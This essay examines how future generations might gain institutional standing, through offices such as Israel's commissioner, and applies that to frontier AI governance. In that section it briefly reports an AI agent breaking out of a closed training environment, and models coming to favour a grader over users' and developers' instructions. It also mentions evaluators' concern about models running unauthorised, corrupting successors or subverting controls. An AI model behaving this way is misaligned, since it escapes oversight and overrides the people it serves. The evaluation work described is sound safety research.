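# Giving future generations institutional standing in decisions about advanced AI

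## Future people and the bodies that speak for them

Future generations, or future people, are people not yet born. Decisions that governments and companies make now about energy, public debt, genetic engineering or artificial intelligence (AI) will shape their lives, but they have no say in those decisions. Since the early 1990s several democracies have set up offices, councils and parliamentary committees to speak for them, and a few courts have let living people sue on their behalf. Arrangements like these give future people institutional standing, meaning a recognised place in a decision procedure from which someone may act for them. Legal standing, the right to bring a case in court, is one form of it. No one yet knows whether something similar could work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that build them. Most of the available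 evidence comes from the record of the existing bodies.

In 1983, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren pointed out that politicians promote the interests of people who can vote them into or out of office, which future people cannot do. They complained that "no special institutional mechanisms exist to secure representation of future people's interests" (quoted in Rose 2024, *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*).

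Elections are only part of the reason democratic laws favour the living. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, calls this bias "presentism" and traces it to four sources. People prefer near benefits to distant ones. Democratic theory treats those who live under a law as the best judges of it, which leaves the judging to people alive now. Office-holders serve limited terms and want results before they leave. And older voters are numerous, so policy tends to favour them. If Thompson is right, removing the worry about re-election would change rather little. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, observes that American presidents in their second term, who cannot stand again, do not seem noticeably more concerned with the long run. This is an impression rather than a study, but it fits Thompson's account.

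Thompson distinguishes presentism from ordinary short-sightedness. A voter who neglects her own old age can learn that she will benefit from saving now. But she won't benefit from a sacrifice for people born after her death, so the case for making it has to rest on something other than her self-interest.

### The all-affected principle

Those other grounds usually start from the all-affected principle. *Representing the Future* (Campos, 2020) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's version, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. A weaker version requires only that decision-makers consider the interests of everyone affected. Future people cannot participate yet, so only the weaker version can apply to them directly.

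Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, find the principle in most, if not all, theories of democracy. They use it to argue that the demos, the people entitled to take part in self-government, should include future generations. Since future people cannot take part themselves, someone has to act as their proxy.

A well-known weakness of the all-affected principle is that it includes almost everybody, since nearly any decision affects nearly anyone a little. Campos adds that if unborn people counted as equals, an indefinitely long future would give them a permanent supermajority over the living. The principle also faces a logical difficulty. F. G. Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy is a method by which a group decides things, so it cannot settle who belongs to the group in the first place (quoted in Tännsjö, *Future People, the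 All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*). Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, distinguishes democracy, which is about self-government, from the all-affected principle, which is a principle of justice.

*Enfranchising the future* (Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey 2019) distinguishes two reasons for representing future people, legitimacy and justice. On the legitimacy argument, a government that leaves out people whom it seriously affects lacks democratic authority over the matter, however well it treats them. On the justice argument, the living have duties to those who come later, and representation is a means of getting them to fulfil those duties. The justice argument seems safer because it doesn't require settling who belongs to the demos, but it sets a harder test. If representation is a means, a body that speaks eloquently for future people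 but changes nothing has failed, and any arrangement that protected them better should replace it.

### What counts as a proxy

Rose examines what such bodies look like and leaves their justification to others. He defines a proxy representative, or proxy, as a staffed public body with regular access to government or parliament, whose function is to bring the presumed interests of future people into decisions across policy areas. He builds this definition from three conditions.

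1. The body has the right function and the access to perform it. A council for climate policy alone does not qualify, and neither does one that sees ministers once a year.
2. Somebody actually holds the post, accepts the charge, and gives future people's interests at least as much weight as those of everyone else the body serves. Laws in Israel and France kept such offices in existence on paper after the posts fell empty, and Rose does not count those years.
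3. Parliament or government recognises the body by granting it formal access. Recognition by future people plays no part, since they cannot give it.

Rose searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 proxies, 16 of which still existed. He sorts them by who may sit on them. Independent guardians are experts who hold no other political office, such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. Internal advisory or coordination bodies consist of serving politicians or officials, such as the German parliament's Advisory Council on Sustainable Development. Stakeholder councils, such as Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development, bring together employers, unions, environmental groups and other interests.

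Rose includes Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future in the definition, but Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that it belongs, because it promotes future interests without claiming to represent future people. The definition excludes lawsuits on behalf of future people. It also excludes bodies inside private companies, because they are not part of government or parliament. Lawsuits and company bodies can still give future people institutional standing.

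### Six powers

A body's membership is a poor guide to how it can affect a decision, so it helps to ask which of six powers it holds. Real bodies or formal proposals for public offices illustrate five of them. The example of the sixth, the power to appoint, has to come from a more radical scheme by the political theorist Andrew Dobson, which Ekeli (2016) examines at length in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*.

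| Power | What the holder may do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| To speak | Offer advice or recommendations | Luxembourg's High Council for Sustainable Development makes recommendations, and the government owes it no explanation for ignoring them |
| To see documents | Obtain information from those who decide | A 2012 proposal for a United Nations High Commissioner for Future Generations included authority to request information |
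| To demand reasons | Make decision-makers follow a recommendation or give written reasons for not doing so (a duty to respond) | Belgium's government must state its reasons when it rejects the Federal Council's advice |
| To delay | Hold up a decision for a time without being able to stop it for good (a suspensive veto) | Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations could delay bills |
| To sue | Challenge a decision in court | Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations had a legal right of action |
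| To appoint | Choose some of the people who decide | In Dobson's scheme, environmental groups would elect a share of the legislature |

Rose classes the duty to respond, the suspensive veto and the right to sue as "hard power" because the people subject to them cannot simply ignore them. Only four of his 25 proxies had any hard power. He lists only instruments that at least one real proxy has held, and none of them resembles the power to appoint.

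Some of these powers work mainly as threats. Ekeli points out that a majority loses time and opportunities when a decision is delayed, which gives it a reason to listen before anyone invokes the power to delay. The powers also depend on one another, because a body that cannot see documents may not learn that there is anything worth delaying. Rose measures only formal capacity, which is not the same as influence, and warns against reading much into small differences between proxies.

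### Representing people who do not exist

Some philosophers object that people who do not exist have no rights, so nobody can owe them anything. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report two answers. The first is that future people will have rights once they exist, and those later rights can limit what others may do beforehand. The second is that some duties hold even though no one has a matching right. Either answer fits the ordinary judgement that it is wrong to bury a slow-leaking poison even if nobody who will drink the water is alive yet.

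Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is harder to answer. Large policies alter who meets whom and when they have children, so most people alive a century after a bad policy would never have existed under a better one. If their lives are worth living, it is difficult to say that the policy made them worse off. Many philosophers resist this conclusion but disagree about where the argument goes wrong. A proxy can partly avoid the problem by asking whether the people alive then, whoever they are, will be able to meet their needs. This sets a minimum standard that doesn't depend on how the same individuals would otherwise have fared.

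Another problem is that future people, unlike voters, cannot authorise anyone to represent them. Campos goes further than most and concludes that political representation of future persons is impossible. On his account, representation conveys existing interests and also creates a relationship in which the representative has duties to the represented. When the represented do not exist, the representative has invented the other party and can attribute anything to it. He applies this argument to Rose's proxies. He argues that because the present political system authorises them and obliges them to consider the future, they represent, if anything, that system's own interest in being informed about the future.

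Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey collect three accounts of representation that do without authorisation:

- Audience representation, from the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, occurs when the relevant audience, such as a court, accepts someone as standing in for a group.
- Surrogate representation, from Jane Mansbridge, rests on shared characteristics or commitments. A gay legislator may represent gay people in districts that never voted for her.
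- Indicative representation, from Philip Pettit, occurs when someone independent and suitably informed acts as the represented would act in their place, as a jury does for the public.

The audience account comes close to conceding Campos's point, since only living people do the recognising. The other two accounts have a separate difficulty, because they depend on knowing something about what future people will be like. Much of this disagreement, though, is about the word "representation". Campos also wants the interests of future people to count, and he proposes to protect them by representing children, who are alive and whom governments already have a duty to represent. A child born today has an interest in reaching eighteen with her rights and prospects intact. Another child, born just before that eighteenth birthday, will have the same interest in her own future. A government that provides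 properly for the older child until she turns eighteen will also have provided for some of the younger child's interests, and the same reasoning extends to later generations as long as each overlaps with the next.

Campos's argument is ingenious and requires no new office, but it is weakest where the effects are slowest. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that young people now alive may benefit more from adapting to climate change, which helps soon, than from cutting emissions, which helps most after they are dead. Campos's chain leaves out any interest that no living child shares, including the interest in avoiding the most distant and least reversible harms. His argument therefore counts against calling a proxy a representative in the full sense, but it does not show that governments can do without someone whose job is to raise those harms.

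### Holding a proxy to account

Living people can object when a representative misjudges their interests. Ekeli stresses that future people can neither punish nor reward anyone at an election, and Setälä adds that they cannot even complain. Public argument exposes many false claims about what a group of living people wants because members of the group contradict them, which future people cannot do.

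Dobson proposed a substitute electorate for future people. He reasoned that environmental groups care about posterity and know something about it, so they should elect special members of parliament and vote them out if they do badly. Ekeli objects that this gives some citizens two votes, unless they surrender their ordinary one. It also chooses a single lobby to represent the future before any debate has taken place, although environmentalists are not the only people who care about posterity, and issues such as pensions and public debt have little to do with the environment. People can reasonably disagree about what is good for future generations, and no movement has privileged access to the answer. The same objection would apply to any plan that made one school of thought about AI the official representative of future generations.

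Young people are another candidate to speak for future people. John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, reports that researchers have found no relationship between age and willingness to support long-term policies, which undercuts the idea that younger voters or legislators would represent future people unprompted. He suggests using citizens' assemblies of young people for retrospective accountability, so that today's decision-makers can expect to be judged later. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey rely on more familiar tools: a clear brief, parliamentary oversight, outside auditors and an attentive press.

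All of these make a proxy answer to somebody other than the people it speaks for, which is a loss no design removes. Oversight by the living can catch laziness and plain dishonesty, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake about the future that the overseers share.

### Not knowing what they will want

Thompson grants that uncertainty is a serious objection. Nobody can be confident that people in the distant future will want national parks, or even need renewable fuels. They will also disagree among themselves, so even a proxy with a perfect forecast would have to choose between them.

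One reply is to keep to interests that any human being is likely to have, such as food, clean air and freedom from chronic disease. These cover a good deal of environmental policy but offer less help with choices about what kind of society people should live in. Those choices also raise a deeper problem, because present decisions partly determine what future people will approve of. Baumann imagines a world divided between a Red and a Blue ideology, either of which could defeat the other permanently. This would be lock-in, an outcome that later people cannot reverse, or can reverse only with great difficulty. Whichever side wins, future people will share its ideology and endorse its victory. Asking what they would approve of therefore gives no guidance, and a government could manufacture approval by propaganda. Baumann discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for prediction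 markets on how people in ten, twenty or thirty years will judge today's policies. Such markets might improve forecasts of approval, but today's policies would still shape the views of the people judging them.

Thompson's reply asks less of a proxy. He argues that uncertainty about what future people will want is a reason to protect their capacity to decide for themselves. Under this view, which he calls democratic trusteeship, the living should try to ensure that later citizens still have competent control over their collective decisions. Rose reports that Shlomo Shoham, who held the Israeli office, described his work similarly. He aimed to safeguard the broadest possible range of choices for future generations and did not try to determine what they would want.

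On this view, a proxy should ask whether future people will still be able to choose, rather than what they will prefer. That question is often easier to answer. It also resolves Baumann's example, which the appeal to approval did not. A trustee should oppose a permanent victory for either side because it would take the choice away. This seems the most usable brief a proxy could have for technologies that might fix institutions or values in place.

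A brief to keep options open still requires judgement. Keeping an option open imposes a burden, often on people who are poor now, and the brief does not specify how much they should bear. Holding back a technology may preserve some choices but postpone others that the technology would have created, so someone must decide which ones matter. Even protective rules can narrow later choices, because a constitutional right that is hard to amend binds the generations it was meant to serve. Baumann also warns that future people may hold worse values than people do now, so a trustee who protects their freedom may enable them to make bad choices.

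### A proxy's own politics

When nobody can contradict a claim about the future, people can easily use it to advance other aims. Baumann raises this worry by asking "who's to judge?" Setälä's examples of claims that people make in the name of future generations include keeping the environment habitable, which few would oppose, but also preserving particular cultural values and rebuilding empires.

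Setälä distinguishes two failures that the objection to proxies tends to conflate. Misrepresentation occurs when someone gets the interests of future people wrong or distorts them to suit an agenda. Negligence occurs when decision-makers give those interests too little weight, or when nobody raises them at all. Abolishing proxies would remove one source of misrepresentation but would not reduce negligence, so the objection is a better argument for scrutinising proxies than for abolishing them. Setälä's preferred remedy is deliberation in groups of randomly selected citizens, who hear experts and test competing claims against one another. She expects this to do more against misrepresentation than against negligence, because the participants are living people whose own interests are at stake.

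Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey would also limit the proxy's remit. An office with clear benchmarks in a defined field has less discretion, and they doubt that one with a sweeping mandate, like the Israeli commissioner's, can be trusted to indicate what future people would do. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's definition, which requires access across policy areas because decisions in any area may affect the future. A designer therefore has to choose between broad access and tighter limits on discretion. A narrow remit probably leaves out less when the long-run risk lies mostly in one field, as it might with frontier AI.

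### Power against democracy

A proxy that can only speak for future people does not threaten anyone's authority, but as its powers grow, so does the objection that unelected people are overruling elected ones on behalf of people who cannot vote. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey raise this objection against courts, which may strike down policies that depend on complicated technical and budgetary trade-offs, and against expert offices, whose supposedly technical work involves moral questions on which experts have no special standing. Thompson gives the worry some historical support, noting that a government that answers to the living is less likely to sacrifice them to a utopian plan for the future.

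The objection applies more strongly to some of the six powers than to others. A body that can speak, read documents or demand reasons leaves the decision with the same people. The power to delay changes only when they decide. A lawsuit can move the decision to a judge, and the power to appoint changes who makes it.

Ekeli's own proposal is a strong power designed to withstand the objection. Any third of the legislators, all elected in the ordinary way, could delay a bill until after the next election or force a referendum on it, held at least a year later. They would first have to make a plausible case that the bill could seriously harm future people. The bill's supporters would then bear the burden of proof, and a constitutional court would settle disputes and could reject a request that looked like ordinary obstruction. A majority of legislators or voters would still make the final decision.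 Ekeli adds that a majority has a weaker claim to legitimacy if it votes without seriously considering the people it affects.

This answers much of the objection, but he concedes that the scheme is useless against a lasting two-thirds majority of short-sighted legislators. Judges would also have to rule on rival forecasts of harm, and Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey consider courts worse equipped for that than legislatures.

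An independent office that elected politicians can abolish gets some democratic legitimacy from them, but it has to work under the threat of abolition. Constitutional protection would make it safer, but Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey think it would also weaken that legitimacy and make the office harder to create. The objection that such a body is undemocratic is much weaker inside a private company, because the public never elected the directors whom a proxy for future people would restrain.

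## Which frontier AI decisions have long-run effects, and who can intervene now

The directors and managers of a few companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI. A proxy for future people would need to know which of those decisions will still matter several generations from now, and whether anyone outside the company can affect them before it is too late. The table lists six such decisions, including whether to publish a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and that people need to run it.

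| Decision | Who decides, and how fast | What outsiders can see | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Company leaders, after months of planning | Usually little until the company announces it | Mostly, by stopping the run or keeping the model unreleased |
| Choosing the values to train into a model | Researchers and leaders, again for each new model | Statements of the intended values, but little of the training | Yes, by retraining, while it controls every copy |
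| Using a model inside the company, including for AI research | Research managers, sometimes within days | Very little | It can withdraw the model but not the research the model speeded up |
| Releasing a model to the public | Company leaders, on a date they choose | A report on the model, and how it behaves in use | Partly, by shutting off access |
| Publishing the weights | Company leaders, with a single upload | The model itself, though often not its training data | No |
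| Changing the company's safety policy | Leaders or directors, possibly in one meeting | The new policy, sometimes only afterwards | Yes, but not what it allowed in the meantime |

### Training a model and using it in-house

A large training run commits the computing power that largely determines how capable a model will be, but a company can still stop. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026),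 OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. In both cases the company itself decided to stop and for how long.

Training also gives a model its values, or at least its habits of judgement. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI a "Model Spec", so outsiders can read what each company intends, but they have much more trouble finding out what the training produced. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes earlier work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model for good answers. As training continued, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

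The choice of a model's values could have the longest-lasting effects of the six decisions. A company can retrain a model whose values turn out badly, but only while it controls the copies and can still recognise the fault. If hundreds of millions of people take advice from a model, it may influence the opinions they later use to judge it. Baumann raised this difficulty about asking what future people would approve of. Models also help train their successors, so a fault may outlast the model it began in.

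A company can use a model to help develop the next one before releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, though with substantial uncertainty.

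Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst problems, such as a misaligned model running without authorisation inside the company or trying to corrupt its successor.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait resembles a suspensive veto, except that Anthropic imposes it on itself and nobody outside can invoke or extend it. Two weeks may be enough for an evaluator to run some tests, but it is hardly enough for a parliamentary committee to arrange a hearing about them.

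### Release, published weights and safety policies

When a company releases a model but runs it on its own servers, it can later restrict the model or shut it off, but it can't undo what users have already done with it. Withdrawing the model also becomes harder as businesses and public services come to depend on it.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible decision. Anyone can copy the file, run it on private machines and retrain it to remove safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, a ban may slow further copying but will not eliminate the copies already made. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, which helps explain why Anthropic would delay a training run to improve security.

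A trustee who wanted to keep later choices open would not have to oppose publishing a model's weights. Publishing them lets independent researchers examine the model and makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology. If a rival would have published something similar three months later, the decision may not change much in the long run. It still deserves more scrutiny beforehand than an ordinary release, because there is little anyone can do afterwards.

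A safety policy sets out the tests and safeguards a company requires before it trains, uses or releases a more capable model. Changing the policy can therefore affect every later decision. The directors can restore the old version at their next meeting, but by then the company may have published weights that the old version would have barred it from publishing.

### The case for looking beyond single releases

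Some researchers doubt that individual decisions like these will matter so much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. They recommend institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

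If this view is right, the long-run effects of AI depend less on any particular release than on what courts, schools, employers and armies do with the technology over the following decades. A proxy for future generations with broad access to government might achieve more than one that focuses on a single release. This seems persuasive for ordinary releases, because companies replace their models often and a model that nobody has found a use for has little effect.

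The argument is less persuasive where a decision reduces what later institutions can do. A legislature can regulate how hospitals use AI ten years after they start, but it cannot recall model weights once they are released. The automation of AI research is harder to judge. METR's estimate suggests that institutions may have less time to adjust than they would have had a few years ago. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Much of the disagreement is about whether faster progress on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones.

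### What the law allows

California's governor vetoed a strict frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

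These large developers must publish a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft (Mayer Brown, 2025). Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new model available. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, which the public cannot observe. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

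Under California's SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. According to DLA Piper (2025), the law does not define a material modification. This publication requirement is weaker than the power some proxies for future generations have had to require a response to their recommendations. The developer gives its reasons after it has acted, and it does not have to answer recommendations from an outside body. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

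New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), sets out what the Act adds:

- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further reporting rules.
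- Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- The attorney general can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own framework.

Because the law penalizes a company for breaking its framework, the state can enforce the company's promises, at least until the company rewrites them. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, so nobody could use it to bring a claim on behalf of future people. Neither state's law lets officials delay a release because they find the developer's risk assessment unconvincing.

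Both laws may also be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Congress could also override state laws directly. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, later leaked, that would have displaced a good deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the bill was better than passing nothing.

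On paper, the European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Its disclosures go directly to regulators, as DWT (2025) notes, whereas California's appear on companies' websites. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows these fines from August 2026. They can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

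The notification rule is unusual because it can alert a regulator before a model is finished. A recall would work well against a model on the developer's own servers but would do little about weights people had already downloaded.

Britain has no comparable law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation there, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. British testing of new models depends on the companies' co-operation. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026.

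### Evaluators inside the companies

The most detailed outside view of frontier development now comes from evaluators who work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six people, who have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

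Earlier terms gave METR less protection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review relied on a single internal report, so it may have contained less that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

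In METR's November assessment of research acceleration, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

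A British parliamentary committee sought the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. A proxy for future people that relied on voluntary disclosure could easily be refused information in the same way.

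OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes an arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

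OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but credits OpenAI for voluntarily letting in capable evaluators.

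Of the six powers, these evaluators have the power to see documents and, within limits, to speak about them. That is more than most outsiders have had. But an evaluator who found something alarming could not delay a training run or release, and would have to rely on the company, a regulator or public opinion to do so.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would base the first limit on whether people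 can still monitor what models do.

Agreed limits of this kind would amount to a power to delay, since a company would have to stop at each threshold until it met the conditions. But as Constantin observes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, it is hard to know who would hold the power. Altman and Brockman also leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without explaining how society would decide.

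The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement between states called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office in the UK Parliament's written answer *USA: Anthropic* (2026), confirmed that AI safety would be at the top of the presidency's agenda. The compact is still a proposal and gives nobody the power to intervene.

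### Whether anyone speaks for future people

None of these laws, evaluator agreements or proposals appears to name future generations or assign anyone to speak for them. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body that guards the company's long-run mission, but neither body was set up as a proxy in Rose's sense.

The closest language concerns human control. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender "humanity's control over its own future", which sounds much like Thompson's democratic trusteeship. The British government likewise wants humans to remain in control. But living people could keep full control of AI and still use it to make permanent decisions for everyone who comes later. In Baumann's example of the Red and Blue ideologies, humans win the final victory. A rule that only required human control would permit that outcome, even though a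 trustee for future people would object to it.

The American state laws have a different gap. California and New York define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition would cover many disasters that future people would also want to avoid, but it ignores how long the damage lasts. It includes a loss of over $1 billion that a city could repair in five years, but leaves out a gradual and permanent loss of self-government. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader because it includes harm to "society as a whole", though it does not mention people not yet born.

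New York's new office could take up such questions without waiting for another institution. From January 2028, it must report to the governor and legislature on safety incidents and include any recommendations for updating the Act. It could recommend a definition that gives extra weight to irreversible harm, but the Act does not require it to consider doing so.

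## Israel: a commissioner who could delay bills

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the post of Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Its only holder, Shlomo Shoham, could delay a bill while he prepared an opinion on it. Nobody outside an AI company yet has a similar power to delay its decisions on behalf of future people.

The idea came from Joseph (Tommy) Lapid, the leader of a small liberal party, who introduced a bill with five colleagues in January 2000. There had been no public campaign for it. In a 2006 chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, Shoham and his colleague Nira Lamay describe the office's creation as a "totally top-down process" and suspect that a proposal from campaigners would have failed.

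According to the bill's explanatory notes, legislators struggle to foresee what a law will do a generation later, especially when technology is changing quickly, and politicians tend to leave long-run problems to a later government. The notes listed pollution, damage to pension funds, genetic engineering and "the consequences of a technological development" as examples of the harm a commissioner might look for. They also cited the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, as a problem that looking ahead sooner might have prevented.

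Lapid wanted an independent corporation that would represent future people before the Knesset and the government. Ministers would have had to consult it before issuing many regulations. The governing coalition would accept only an internal adviser to the Knesset, paid from the Knesset's budget. The final law also cut the commissioner's term from seven years to five and dropped Lapid's definition of future generations as people not yet born. But it added a right to reasonable time for preparing an opinion, which became the office's strongest power.

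### Choosing the commissioner

Candidates needed a degree and five years' experience in one of the fields the law listed, and must have stayed out of party politics for two years. Three academics and the chairs of three Knesset committees examined them and recommended at least two, each backed by at least four of the six. The Speaker of the Knesset then appointed one with the approval of its House Committee, which handles the parliament's internal affairs.

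Neither the politicians nor the academics could recommend a candidate without votes from the other group, although the House Committee had picked the academics. The Speaker and the House Committee could also dismiss the commissioner for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, after a hearing. The procedure therefore kept active party politicians out of the post but left the commissioner dependent on the Knesset's leaders.

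Shoham was a retired judge and had been legal adviser to the Knesset's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee. He attended in that role when the committee took up Lapid's bill in July 2000, according to its *Protocol No. 159* (2000). Shoham and Lamay think this background helped members accept the office as part of the parliament. He presumably also learned from it at what points a committee's work could be delayed.

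### What the law let him do

The law listed twelve fields. Technology was one of them, along with science, health, education, the economy, justice, demography, development, quality of life, planning and construction, natural resources and the environment. The Constitution, Law and Justice Committee could add others. Defence and foreign affairs were outside the commissioner's remit. In a brochure that the World Future Council posted in 2016, the Knesset Commission for Future Generations sets out how he could intervene:

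1. The Knesset's secretariat sent him every bill, and its committees sent him the regulations that needed their approval, apart from confidential ones.
2. He decided which of them mattered to future generations and notified the Speaker or the committee.
3. The committee's chair had to invite him to the debates, with enough warning for him to collect data and prepare an opinion.
4. The committee discussed his opinion, and a summary of it went to the full Knesset with the bill.

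The committee could reject his advice without explaining why. He could not challenge a law in court, a power Hungary's ombudsman later had. He had three of the six powers: he could speak, see documents and delay bills.

The commissioner had access to documents from every body that Israel's State Comptroller audits, including ministries, local authorities and state companies. A minister could withhold material that might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to release the rest. Shoham and Lamay say this access gave him an advantage over ordinary members of the Knesset, who often did not know what ministries were doing. For example, he obtained results from the monitoring of water pollution and asked for the internal records of a committee that approved genetic experiments on people.

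Shoham also demanded the medical files of workers at a state-owned chemical plant that had closed in 2004, along with its safety rules and inspection reports. Most of the workers had turned out to be ill. The government was doing nothing, so he gave the information to the press. By his account, this led to a public campaign and eventually to legal attention. The Knesset had no bill on the subject for him to delay, so he used his power to demand information instead. He could not have demanded it from an ordinary private company.

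### Delay as bargaining power

The law directs committee chairs to allow the commissioner "reasonable time – at his discretion". It does not mention a veto, set a maximum number of days or penalize a committee that goes ahead without him. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, take the wording to mean that the commissioner decided how long he needed, which they consider equivalent to a suspensive veto. Shoham and Lamay more cautiously call the power an "implied authority" to create a delay. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, an online profile of the office, reports the World Future Council's view that he had an informal veto over law-making. That overstates his power if it means he could stop a bill, because a majority willing to wait could still pass it.

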